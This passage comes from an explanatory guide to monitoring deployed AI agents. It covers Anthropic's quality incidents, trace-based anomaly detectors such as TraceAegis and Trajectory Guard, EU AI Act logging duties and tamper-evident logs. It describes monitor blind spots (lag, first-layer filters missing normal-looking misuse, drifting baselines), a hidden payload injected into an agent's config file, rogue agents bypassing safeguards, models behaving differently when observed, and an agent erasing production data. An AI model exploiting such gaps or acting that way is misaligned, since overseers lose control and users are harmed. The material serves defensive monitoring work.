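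Anthropic ran regular benchmarks and tried changes on small groups before wider release. It says the benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The benchmarks were also noisy, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's traffic change.

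The company promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

### April 2026: three product changes

Users complained again in early March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, which also affected its Agent SDK and Claude Cowork products:

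| Change | Dates in effect | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Fault in clearing old reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

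Anthropic gives no percentages for these. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but the problems were in the software around the models. The models behind Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the endpoint tests in the previous section would have found nothing.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the decline.

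The caching fault was an ordinary programming error. When a user returned after an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once to save money. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn of the session, so Claude kept working without its record of why it had made earlier choices. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the fault also used up their allowances faster. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and trial use by staff. The fault appeared only in old sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

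A system-prompt line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. Anthropic later investigated by removing prompt lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will go through a longer trial period and then a gradual release. Anthropic is also improving its automatic code review. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories, the model found the caching error, which Opus 4.6 had missed.

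In both years, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The tests it promised in 2025 may have improved its checks on the serving systems, but users still noticed the 2026 problems first.

### What an overall average hides

The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose Claude normally handles 90% of requests well, but the wrong servers handled only 60% well. The overall rate would fall by 0.8% of 30 points, or 0.24 points, to 89.76%. To detect that drop reliably, Anthropic would need to grade about 245,000 requests from before the bug and as many from after it began. If it instead compared requests sent to the wrong servers with the rest, about 30 graded requests from each group would be enough.

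The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm affects users. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misdirected message, and some had many, while others saw no problem. In 2026 the three changes affected different groups at different times, which Anthropic says made the combined effect look like broad, inconsistent degradation.

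Li found the same effect in simulations where quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the strong model graded 30% of items. A monitor with a separate e-process for each topic and quality score could detect it with the same amount of grading.

Separate monitoring runs many tests at once, so it needs a Bonferroni correction. Li's monitor for the first dataset covered six topics and five scores, or 30 combinations. To keep the overall false-alarm chance at 10%, the test score for each combination had to reach 300, compared with 10 for a single test. Because test scores grow by multiplication, reaching 300 takes about two and a half times as many graded cases as reaching 10 for a decline of the same size.

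The shop has to choose its groups before it knows where the fault will be. It can't tell which of the provider's servers answered a call, but it can record the model name, its own software version, the type of complaint and how long the session had been idle. If it records idle time, a fault like the one in Claude Code would show up as a difference between customers who replied at once and those who returned after a long break.

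## How is abnormal behaviour by an agent detected?

The refund agent may handle almost every complaint well and still do something strange in one conversation, such as looking up the same order 400 times. None of the shop's rules forbids that, and the monthly averages would hardly change. To notice it, the shop needs a detailed record of each conversation and some idea of what the agent normally does.

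### What a trace records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. As OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, a trace consists of spans, each of which records one piece of work. A span has a name, a start and end time, a status, and attributes, which are labelled details such as an order number. It also contains the ID of its trace and, unless it is the first span, the ID of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. The trace for the broken lamp might look like this, with invented times and token counts:

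| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the agent | None | 0.0 s | 5.7 s | Agent version 3.2 |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 0.0 s | 1.4 s | 1,900 tokens in, 40 out |
| 3. Tool call: look up order | 1 | 1.4 s | 0.2 s | Order 4417 |
| 4. Model call | 1 | 1.6 s | 1.5 s | 2,050 tokens in, 45 out |
| 5. Tool call: issue refund | 1 | 3.1 s | 0.6 s | Order 4417, 4,800 cents |
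| 6. Model call | 1 | 3.7 s | 2.0 s | 2,140 tokens in, 90 out |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names of attributes recorded in traces, so one monitoring program can read traces from different agents. These attributes include the agent's version, the model it requested, the model that answered, and the reason the model stopped generating. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for a tool call's arguments and result. In OpenTelemetry, a trace is the path of a single request, so a customer who sends three messages may produce three traces, which a monitor can join using a shared conversation ID.

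Message text is optional because it often contains personal data. Without it, a monitor can detect that the agent paid a refund but not what the customer asked for. The status field only shows whether an operation failed technically, so a refund to the wrong person looks the same as a correct one.

### What counts as abnormal

A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour, usually based on past traces. An anomaly is behaviour that differs from the baseline by more than a chosen amount. Suppose the shop's conversations contain 2.1 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A conversation with eight calls is (8 − 2.1) / 0.6 = 9.8 standard deviations above the average. The agent may be stuck in a loop, or it may be making four lookups and four refunds for a customer who received a broken item in each of four orders.

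The shop could instead flag the most unusual 0.5% of its 10,000 monthly conversations. It would then get 50 flags every month, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

In *Day 22｜行為異常告警*, a practitioner's guide in Chinese, Fngi (2026) recommends comparing an agent's current behaviour with its own behaviour over the last 7 or 14 days, because one agent may normally need three steps for a task and another eight. Fngi also suggests tracking which tools the agent chooses, how often the model's answers end abnormally, and how often people have to intervene.

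It helps to separate three kinds of anomaly, because they leave different evidence:

| Anomaly | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual order of calls | The agent issues a refund before looking up the order | The sequence of tool calls |
| Action that doesn't fit the task | A customer asks for a delivery date and the agent pays a refund | The request and the calls together |
| Runaway operation | The agent looks up the same order 400 times | Counts, token use and duration |

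A program that only counts calls could find the 400 lookups but would miss the unrequested refund.

### Google's layered monitor

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview since September 2026, looks for all three kinds. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis:

1. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan the agent's traffic and select unusual sessions.
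2. A language model reads the selected sessions, decides whether each is a threat, and explains its verdict.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes Google's example of an agent with a tool for listing a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the tool repeatedly, with a different offset (the number of items to skip) each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. These calls cause no errors and may not break any explicit rule.

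If the catalogue had 5,000 items, the agent would make 50 calls with offsets of 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 4,900. A limit of 100 items per call wouldn't prevent this, since every call stays within it. A statistical check could flag the session because 50 nearly identical calls are unusual. The offsets would show that the agent was copying the catalogue rather than retrying a failed call. But an employee taking stock and a competitor collecting prices could both produce these calls, so the verdict depends on what the conversation shows about the user's purpose.

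As with the two-stage misuse classifiers, the lightweight first layer limits what the system can find. If the agent looks up an order once and then pays an undeserved $48 refund, the number and sequence of its calls are normal, so the first layer may not pass that session to the language model.

Google's default detectors cover four categories from a list of risks for AI agents by OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security:

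| OWASP category | What Google looks for | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | Dangerous combinations of tools, manipulated arguments, hidden instructions in outside text | Text hidden in an order note makes the agent raise a refund |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Use of authority that the person asking doesn't have | A customer persuades the agent to open someone else's order |
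| Cascading failures (ASI08) | Spreading faults, endless loops and repeated retries | The payment system is slow, so the agent keeps resending a refund |
| Rogue agents (ASI10) | An agent that abandons its role or bypasses its safeguards | The agent starts negotiating prices with suppliers |

A fifth detector checks for excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity. Google is also working on a way for customers to define their own anomalies by combining ordinary language with fixed rules, and to test those definitions on past traffic.

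The service works only with agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime and were built with the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit. The company must switch on OpenTelemetry tracing, record the text of prompts and responses, and store the logs in Google's US multi-region, so a shop that has to keep its customers' messages in Europe couldn't use the preview. Google lists eligible agents automatically but doesn't analyse their traces until the company enables the service for them.

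### Two minutes behind the agent

Agent Anomaly Detection works out-of-band, and a newer part of the service shows how far it can lag behind the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, describes a detector for wasted tokens that runs about two minutes behind the conversation. It looks for three patterns:

- a user asks for an unusually large amount of text in one reply
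- the assistant keeps rewriting its last answer without going back to the source material
- a user keeps asking for more variations without working towards a finished result

A high token count alone is weak evidence of abnormal behaviour, because a lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts also uses many tokens. The detector therefore first checks for warning signs, such as a sharp rise in tokens from one reply to the next. It then uses Google's Gemini model to assess from the whole exchange whether the work is legitimate.

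Google tested this on simulated reviews of legal documents. With the new detector, the service caught 76% of deliberately wasteful sessions, up from 29%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. However, Google designed both the misuse and the test.

A two-minute delay is acceptable when an agent is only wasting tokens. A looping agent that makes a call every two seconds makes about 60 calls in that time, which costs little compared with a loop that runs all night. The delay matters much more when an action is irreversible. The agent at PocketOS erased the production data in nine seconds, so a monitor with a two-minute delay could only have reported the loss. For these actions, a company needs an inline check, such as Google's semantic governance service.

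### Learning the usual order of calls

The Sapien system enforces a permitted sequence of calls that a person or a model has written. TraceAegis, which Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, developed at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, learns the sequence from past traces instead. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments:

1. TraceAegis collects the tool calls from past normal runs, with their arguments and results. A gateway's logs are enough, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.
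2. It arranges the tools in levels. Tools that interpret symptoms come first. The tools for individual departments share a lower level, because the agent may call them in any order.
3. It uses the levels to split each run into short units. A run that interprets the symptoms and then calls orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
4. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurs. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
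5. TraceAegis splits each new run in the same way. It flags the run if a unit has never occurred before, or if a familiar unit occurs under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department.

For the refund agent, a refund without a lookup would be an unfamiliar unit. A lookup followed by a refund would be familiar, but it would occur under the wrong conditions if the customer had only asked for a delivery date.

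Splitting the runs matters a great deal. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 on the clinic agent, and only 0.756 without the levels. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers also tested an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging the runs directly. The published scores correspond to these counts, out of 300 abnormal and 300 normal runs for each agent:

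| Language model and agent | Anomalies found, model alone | Anomalies found, TraceAegis | False alarms, model alone | False alarms, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 233 | 289 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 227 | 280 | 12 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B, clinic | 228 | 280 | 157 | 108 |

TraceAegis found more anomalies in every case, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 36%. Even at 3%, the shop would get more than 300 false alarms a month, probably far more than the number of abnormal conversations.

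The researchers then tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers attacked the agent, for instance with a hidden payload in a configuration file that made it write its report before finishing its checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated runs (94%), but the paper reports no false positive rate for this test.

### Comparing the steps with the task

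Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, describes a much smaller model that checks whether an agent's steps suit its task. It turns the task into a list of 128 numbers and, reading the steps in order, turns the whole sequence into another list of 128. Its training has two goals:

- The lists for a task and its own steps should be close together, and the lists for a task and another task's steps far apart.
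- The model should be able to reconstruct the steps from their list. It learns to do this for normal sequences, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual one.

Training minimizes the sum of the two errors:

total error = task-matching error + 0.5 × reconstruction error

If the refund agent paid a refund when the customer had asked for a delivery date, the matching score should reveal the mismatch. A jumbled sequence of steps should raise the reconstruction score. Using both gave an F1 score of 0.92 on validation data, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. Simpler methods that average all the steps reached at most 0.69, because one bad step hardly changes the average of ten.

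Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal sequences and used GPT-5 to create abnormal ones for testing by inserting one to three wrong steps. The model again scored 0.92 on the test data, slightly below the 0.95 of the best language-model judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more, since the same 128 numbers have to represent more steps.

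Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. A check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 557 for the fastest judge, a reported 17-fold speed-up. The judges ran through APIs, so their times may include network delays. On an ordinary processor, Trajectory Guard takes 161 milliseconds, which is only about 3.5 times faster than the fastest judge. Either version could run inline before a refund, or serve as a fast first layer in a system like Google's.

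### Finding the step that went wrong

An employee who gets a flag on a 40-step run has to find out what happened. TrajAD, a system by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, tries to name the first faulty step as well as flag the run. The researchers made their training data from successful runs in an existing collection:

1. They chose a step, usually in the middle of the run.
2. They inserted a fault. It could be a wrong argument, a pointless loop, or a message that the task was complete, which the agent then ignored.
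3. A language model wrote the rest of the run as if the fault had really happened.

The researchers paired each faulty run with its original, for 63,484 runs in total. People who reviewed 500 of these runs agreed with the label for the faulty step in 94.5% of cases. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a run, including the agent's written reasoning, and report whether and where the run went wrong.

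| Model | F1 score | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 0.70 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 0.68 | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 0.82 | 53.8% |

An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and a roughly matching description of the fault. The researchers added the second condition after finding that models often guessed the number without identifying the fault.

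Training clearly helped, but TrajAD still identified the wrong step or misdescribed the fault in almost half the cases. The paper concludes that larger general models don't solve the problem. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't support that conclusion for today's leading models.

The researchers also trained a version without any tasks set in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. It detected faulty runs almost as well as a version trained on them (F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.84), but identified the faulty step in only 38% of cases, compared with 53% for the other version. A company could therefore probably use such a detector on a new kind of work, but shouldn't rely on it to locate the fault without examples from that work.

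### Do artificial anomalies predict real ones?

Researchers use artificial anomalies because real ones are rare and somebody has to label them. But a detector may learn to recognize how the anomalies were made. In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote everything after the inserted fault, while the normal runs kept their original text. A detector could score well partly by detecting the change of style. The test on physical tasks doesn't rule this out, because the same procedure created the faults there.

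Advani acknowledges a similar risk of circularity and also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections:

| Test data | Abnormal runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies created by GPT-5 | 836 | 91% |
| RAS-Eval, a security benchmark | 3,802 | 86% |
| Who&When, logs of failures in systems of several agents | 184 | 92% |

The small drop in recall is encouraging, but neither outside collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have reached 100% recall. Judging by its scores, Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of normal runs on the artificial test set, but nobody has shown that the rate stays that low elsewhere.

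TraceAegis also performed about as well in the company test as on its benchmarks, but the attacks in that test were deliberate manipulations by people who knew what they were testing, not faults that arose in ordinary work. The evidence suggests that these detectors can recognize some anomalies they weren't built around. There is much less evidence about how many false alarms they would raise in live traffic, which largely determines whether people keep reading the flags.

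The shop can measure that in a log-only trial, like the one for its 30-day rule, by having an employee check a random sample of the flags. It could stage some failures to estimate recall, but these would again be artificial.

### When normal behaviour changes

Legitimate behaviour looks abnormal when it is new. Suppose the shop gives the agent a fourth tool, which sends a replacement, and the agent uses it in 8% of conversations, or 800 in the first month. TraceAegis would flag all 800 because the tool is not in its baseline. The shop could prevent most of these flags by adding traces from its own tests of the tool to the baseline before launch. Fngi advises investigating anomalies rather than treating them as proof of a fault, and collecting the alerts in a daily summary instead of waking an engineer.

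A baseline can also contain bad behaviour. If the agent sometimes paid refunds without a lookup while the shop was collecting "normal" traces, TraceAegis would treat this as normal. More data wouldn't correct the mistake, because TraceAegis adds new relations between tools but never removes old ones. The shop would have to delete the bad traces and rebuild the baseline.

A rolling baseline drops old behaviour, but it can also absorb a slow change. Suppose fraudsters increase a shop's refunds by 2% a day, and the shop raises an alarm when a day's total is 30% above the average of the previous 14 days. The total will settle at about 16% above that average, so the alarm will never sound, even though refunds double every five weeks. A comparison with a fixed reference period would trigger the alarm after 14 days. The shop should therefore use both baselines, and have someone review the fixed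 period before relying on it.

Updates to the model cause a similar problem. A new version may check a customer's past orders before every refund, which changes the sequence of calls and the token count in thousands of conversations at once. Because traces can record the agent's version and the model that answered, the shop can keep a separate baseline for each combination. It receives about 330 refund requests a day, so collecting 1,300 normal traces, the number the TraceAegis researchers generated for each agent, would take around four days. The detector would be least reliable during those days, when a new version is also most likely to have undiscovered faults.

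The shop could shorten the gap by running the new version on past complaints before release and using the resulting traces as a first baseline. But a model may behave differently when it is observed, so the shop should replace these traces with reviewed ones from real conversations as soon as it has enough.

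## What shows whether a deployed system complies with the law and with its own policies?

An anomaly detector can't tell whether an agent's usual behaviour is lawful. Compliance needs an outside standard, and it raises three separate questions:

| Question | Evidence for the refund agent | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action break a rule? | The call, the facts behind it and the policy engine's decision | The shop's rule may not match the law |
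| Is every required control switched on for every agent? | A list of all agents with their settings | The list may omit an agent |
| Can the shop prove both a year from now? | Records that nobody could quietly alter | An event that nobody recorded leaves no gap |

The gateway checks individual actions, but only against the rules the shop has given it. In the EU, a seller is generally liable for two years for defects present at delivery, and normally has to repair or replace the item before the customer can claim a refund. The shop's 30-day limit is harmless if it only restricts what the agent may pay without involving an employee. But if the agent tells a customer whose lamp failed after 45 days that nothing can be done, the shop has probably broken the law, even though the log shows a correct denial under its policy.

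### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies most of its monitoring duties to high-risk systems. Annex III lists fields in which systems can be high-risk, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices. A refund agent almost certainly falls under neither, but an agent that ranked job applicants for the shop would be high-risk. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A shop that built and used its own hiring agent would be both.

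Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, so providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events to log.

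The appliedAI Institute suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, changes made by users and breaches of performance limits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of system events are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A log might show that the hiring agent recommended a rejection and that a recruiter confirmed it four seconds later, but not whether anyone had told the recruiter to read the application first.

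**Retention and use (Articles 19 and 26).** Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period. *Record-Keeping*, a set of compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the minimum for deployers as six months. The minimum for providers is the same. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks to the provider.

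Article 72 requires the provider to have a written plan for collecting and reviewing information from actual use after sale, so that it can tell when the system needs correcting. Much of this information is in the deployers' logs, which may be hard to obtain. Rao and colleagues, citing other research, write that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

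**Serious incidents (Article 73).** The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
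- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. The provider has 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, and two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer discovers on 1 March that its hiring agent has rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, but tells the provider only on 12 March, the provider may have just four days left. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

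The law firm Hunton notes that the draft guidance on this article counts downtime, unexpected behaviour and large drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. Monitors for drift and anomalies can therefore provide some of the evidence. The provider must still show that one of the listed harms occurred and that the system probably caused it.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. The provider should therefore save the exact version, settings and traces before anyone tries a fix.

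### Which duties apply in December 2026

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed several of these duties:

| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | Model provider | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
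| Build in automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | No |
| Keep the logs (Article 19) | Provider of a high-risk system | No |
| Monitor the system and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | No |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | Provider of a high-risk system | Formally yes, but with doubtful effect |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider of a high-risk system | Formally yes, but with doubtful effect |

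Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the fields in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

Articles 72 and 73, in the last two rows of the table, apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and these articles are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* accordingly treats both articles as in force for Annex I products.

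Because of two other provisions, these articles apply to few systems. The rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in a postponed section. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On that reading, a provider that launched a hiring agent today would have no duty to report incidents before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment was published, notes that the European Commission had not yet issued its final guidance on Article 73. Until the legal position is clearer, a provider whose system causes serious harm would be wise to report it anyway.

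The exemption may also be short-lived for products built on language models, because their providers change them often. A record of every change to the model, prompts and tools would help a provider show whether the design has changed significantly. A company that relies on someone else's endpoint would also need the change tests described earlier.

Even a provider that wants to report may have trouble finding the right authority. The EU's AI Office handles many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, while national authorities handle most others. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of countries had named the contact point for their authorities.

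In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents that, unlike the EU's rules, doesn't depend on a list of high-risk fields. It recommends that organizations limit each agent's access to tools and data, make particular people accountable, require approval at important points, and keep monitoring after deployment. Most of the EU's monitoring duties don't apply to the refund agent, but Singapore's guidance does. The framework itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, though other laws still apply.

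### Turning one duty into a test

The law firm Reed Smith confirms that Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI that interacts directly with people. If the shop built the refund agent for its own use, it must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The information has to be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The shop could monitor this duty as follows:

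1. **Log fields.** For each conversation, record the session ID, the channel (website or phone app), the language, the agent's version, the version of the notice, the time the notice appeared and the time of the first exchange.
2. **Test.** Check that an approved notice in the right language appeared no later than the first exchange.
3. **Alert.** Open a ticket for any failure, and call an engineer after three failures in a row on the same channel.
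4. **Evidence.** Keep daily totals of passes and failures, a screenshot of each notice with the name of the person who approved it, the version of the test, and the cause and repair of each failure.

Here are three invented conversations:

| Session | Notice appeared | First exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:00 | 10:00:06 | Pass |
| B | 10:02:11 | 10:02:08 | Fail, because the notice came three seconds late |
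| C | No record | 10:05:40 | Fail, because the notice or its record is missing |

The test involves no estimate, but its result can still be wrong. In session C, the customer may have received the notice even though the logging failed, so an employee should open the app and check whether the notice appears. The shop should also stage a conversation without a notice every day to make sure the alert still works.

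A conversation can pass this test even if the notice was in pale grey text at the bottom of the screen. To find out whether the notice was clear, the shop would have to show it to some customers and ask what they understood.

Other duties are even harder to express as a test. The Act requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but attendance records from a course don't show whether anyone at the shop can now recognize a bad decision. Software can find that the hiring agent rejects women more often than men, but deciding whether this is unlawful discrimination requires a legal assessment of the reasons. The duty of human oversight is also hard to test, since a log of approvals doesn't show how carefully anyone considered them. For such duties, a monitor can select cases for a lawyer or another specialist to review, and the shop can keep the reviewer's written reasoning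 as evidence.

### Checking controls across many agents

A company may have dozens of agents built by different teams. Even if none has broken a rule, one may be running without the controls the company requires.

In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, an administrator can write a policy stating which safeguards every model deployment in a chosen part of the company's cloud account must have, such as filters for harmful content and protection against prompt injection. A deployment is a model that the company has set up for its agents to call. Foundry's compliance view compares each deployment's settings with the policy and lists the deployments that fall short, so the administrator can correct them.

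If a company has 40 agents and requires five controls on each, it has 200 settings to check. If 194 are correct, coverage is 97%. The percentage doesn't show which agents have the gaps, and five of the six could be on the one agent that pays refunds. The company should therefore rank the gaps by what each agent can do, with agents that move money or delete data at the top.

The figure is also accurate only if the list of agents is complete. If another ten agents run outside the platform with none of the controls, true coverage is 194 out of 250, or 78%, while the screen still shows 97%. To find the missing agents, the company can compare its list with the identities in the logs of its payment system, databases and model providers, and investigate any that are not on the list.

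A setting can also be correct while the control does nothing useful. For example, a filter may be on but have a threshold so high that it never blocks anything. The company should therefore test every control with a request it should block, as the shop does with its refund rules. It should also date the results, because today's settings screen doesn't show whether the filter was on last March.

### Violations that few companies track

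In the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues held in 2025, participants said that many organizations don't monitor violations of their own terms of service. One example of a violation was a customer fine-tuning a model (training it further) and then using it to generate child sexual abuse material. The workshop report also cites research that found little public information about how developers respond to violations or whether they allow appeals. The workshops can't show what share of organizations fail to monitor violations.

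The participants struggled mainly with what to monitor for compliance, rather than how. They mentioned the complexity of policies that change and differ between jurisdictions. A shop that sells in several countries might need different refund rules in each, and all of them could change during the year. Each decision record should therefore include the customer's country and the version of the policy in force. Otherwise an auditor could judge a refund refused in March by a rule introduced in June.

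One participant questioned the whole basis of internal monitoring:

> "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

It is reasonable to doubt a company that checks its own compliance, because it chooses the tests, runs them and stores the results. If a shop's managers discovered that its AI agent had wrongly refused hundreds of customers, they would have a motive to change the records. An outside auditor could rerun the tests on the original logs, but would need a way to tell whether anyone had altered them.

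### A log that reveals later edits

A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint called a hash. Each new hash is computed from both the new record and the previous hash, so the records form a chain.

The principle also works with a toy function. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund in cents, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0:

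| Record | Refund in cents | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 7 × 0 + 4,800 = 4,800 | 812 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 7 × 812 + 2,500 = 8,184 | 208 |
| 3 | 9,900 | 7 × 208 + 9,900 = 11,356 | 389 |

Suppose someone later changes the second refund to 1,500 cents. Its hash should now be 205, but the log still contains 208, so a check exposes the edit. The person could replace 208 with 205, but then the third hash would have to change from 389 to 368, and so would every hash after it.

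Adding 997 cents to a refund leaves the toy function's hash unchanged, so it is easy to alter a record without being detected. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate the entire chain. To make this detectable, the shop can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every night. If the auditor received 389 on Monday and the same three records produce 368 on Friday, someone changed them in between. Records written since the last hash was sent remain unprotected, so the shop should send hashes more often if the log covers large payments.

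The chain proves that the records haven't changed since the auditor received the hash, but not that they were true when they were written. If the agent program recorded a refund of $48 and the payment system paid $480, the chain would preserve the wrong figure.

An intact chain also can't show that the shop logged every event. If an agent paid a refund through a forgotten access token, it would leave no record and no break in the chain. The shop can look for missing entries by comparing the log with another source's records. If the bank reports 1,003 refunds for a month and the log contains 1,000, three payments need investigating. This works for payments because the bank keeps its own records of them. If the agent wrongly refused a customer in an unlogged conversation, neither record would include it.

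### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Complaints about broken lamps contain names and addresses, and sometimes details about a customer's health. The amended AI Act states that EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the Act. That law requires them to collect only the data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A duty to keep logs therefore doesn't allow a company to store every conversation for years. The six-month minimum applies only to high-risk systems, so the company can't rely on it to justify keeping the refund agent's logs.

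The shop could store its records of decisions separately from the text of conversations. For each decision, it might keep the time, amount, rule version and result for as long as customers can still bring claims. It could let only a few employees read the conversation text and delete it after a few weeks unless someone has disputed the decision. However, a problem discovered a year later may be impossible to investigate fully because the customers' own words would be gone.

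Removing a record from a tamper-evident log causes another problem, because it breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by storing personal data outside the chain and putting only a hash of it in the chain. If a customer is entitled to have the data erased, the shop deletes the original text and the chain stays intact. A plain hash of something short is easy to reverse, though. Anyone could calculate the hashes of all 10,000 possible four-digit order numbers and look for a match. The shop should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, store that value with the original text, and delete both together.

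Checks for discrimination create the opposite difficulty, because they may require sensitive data that the shop never collected. To find out whether the agent refuses customers of one ethnic group more often, the shop would have to know or estimate their ethnicity. The European Union amendments allow providers and deployers of ordinary AI systems to process such data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias likely to cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The provision doesn't require such checks, so a shop that never looks for this kind of bias wouldn't violate it.

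## What can a system correct by itself after a problem is detected?

If an update on a Friday evening doubles the refund agent's mistakes, the shop's staff may not find out until Monday. By then the agent will have handled more than 800 further complaints. An automatic response could start within minutes, but it could also be wrong, and nobody would be there to stop it.

### A loop of four steps

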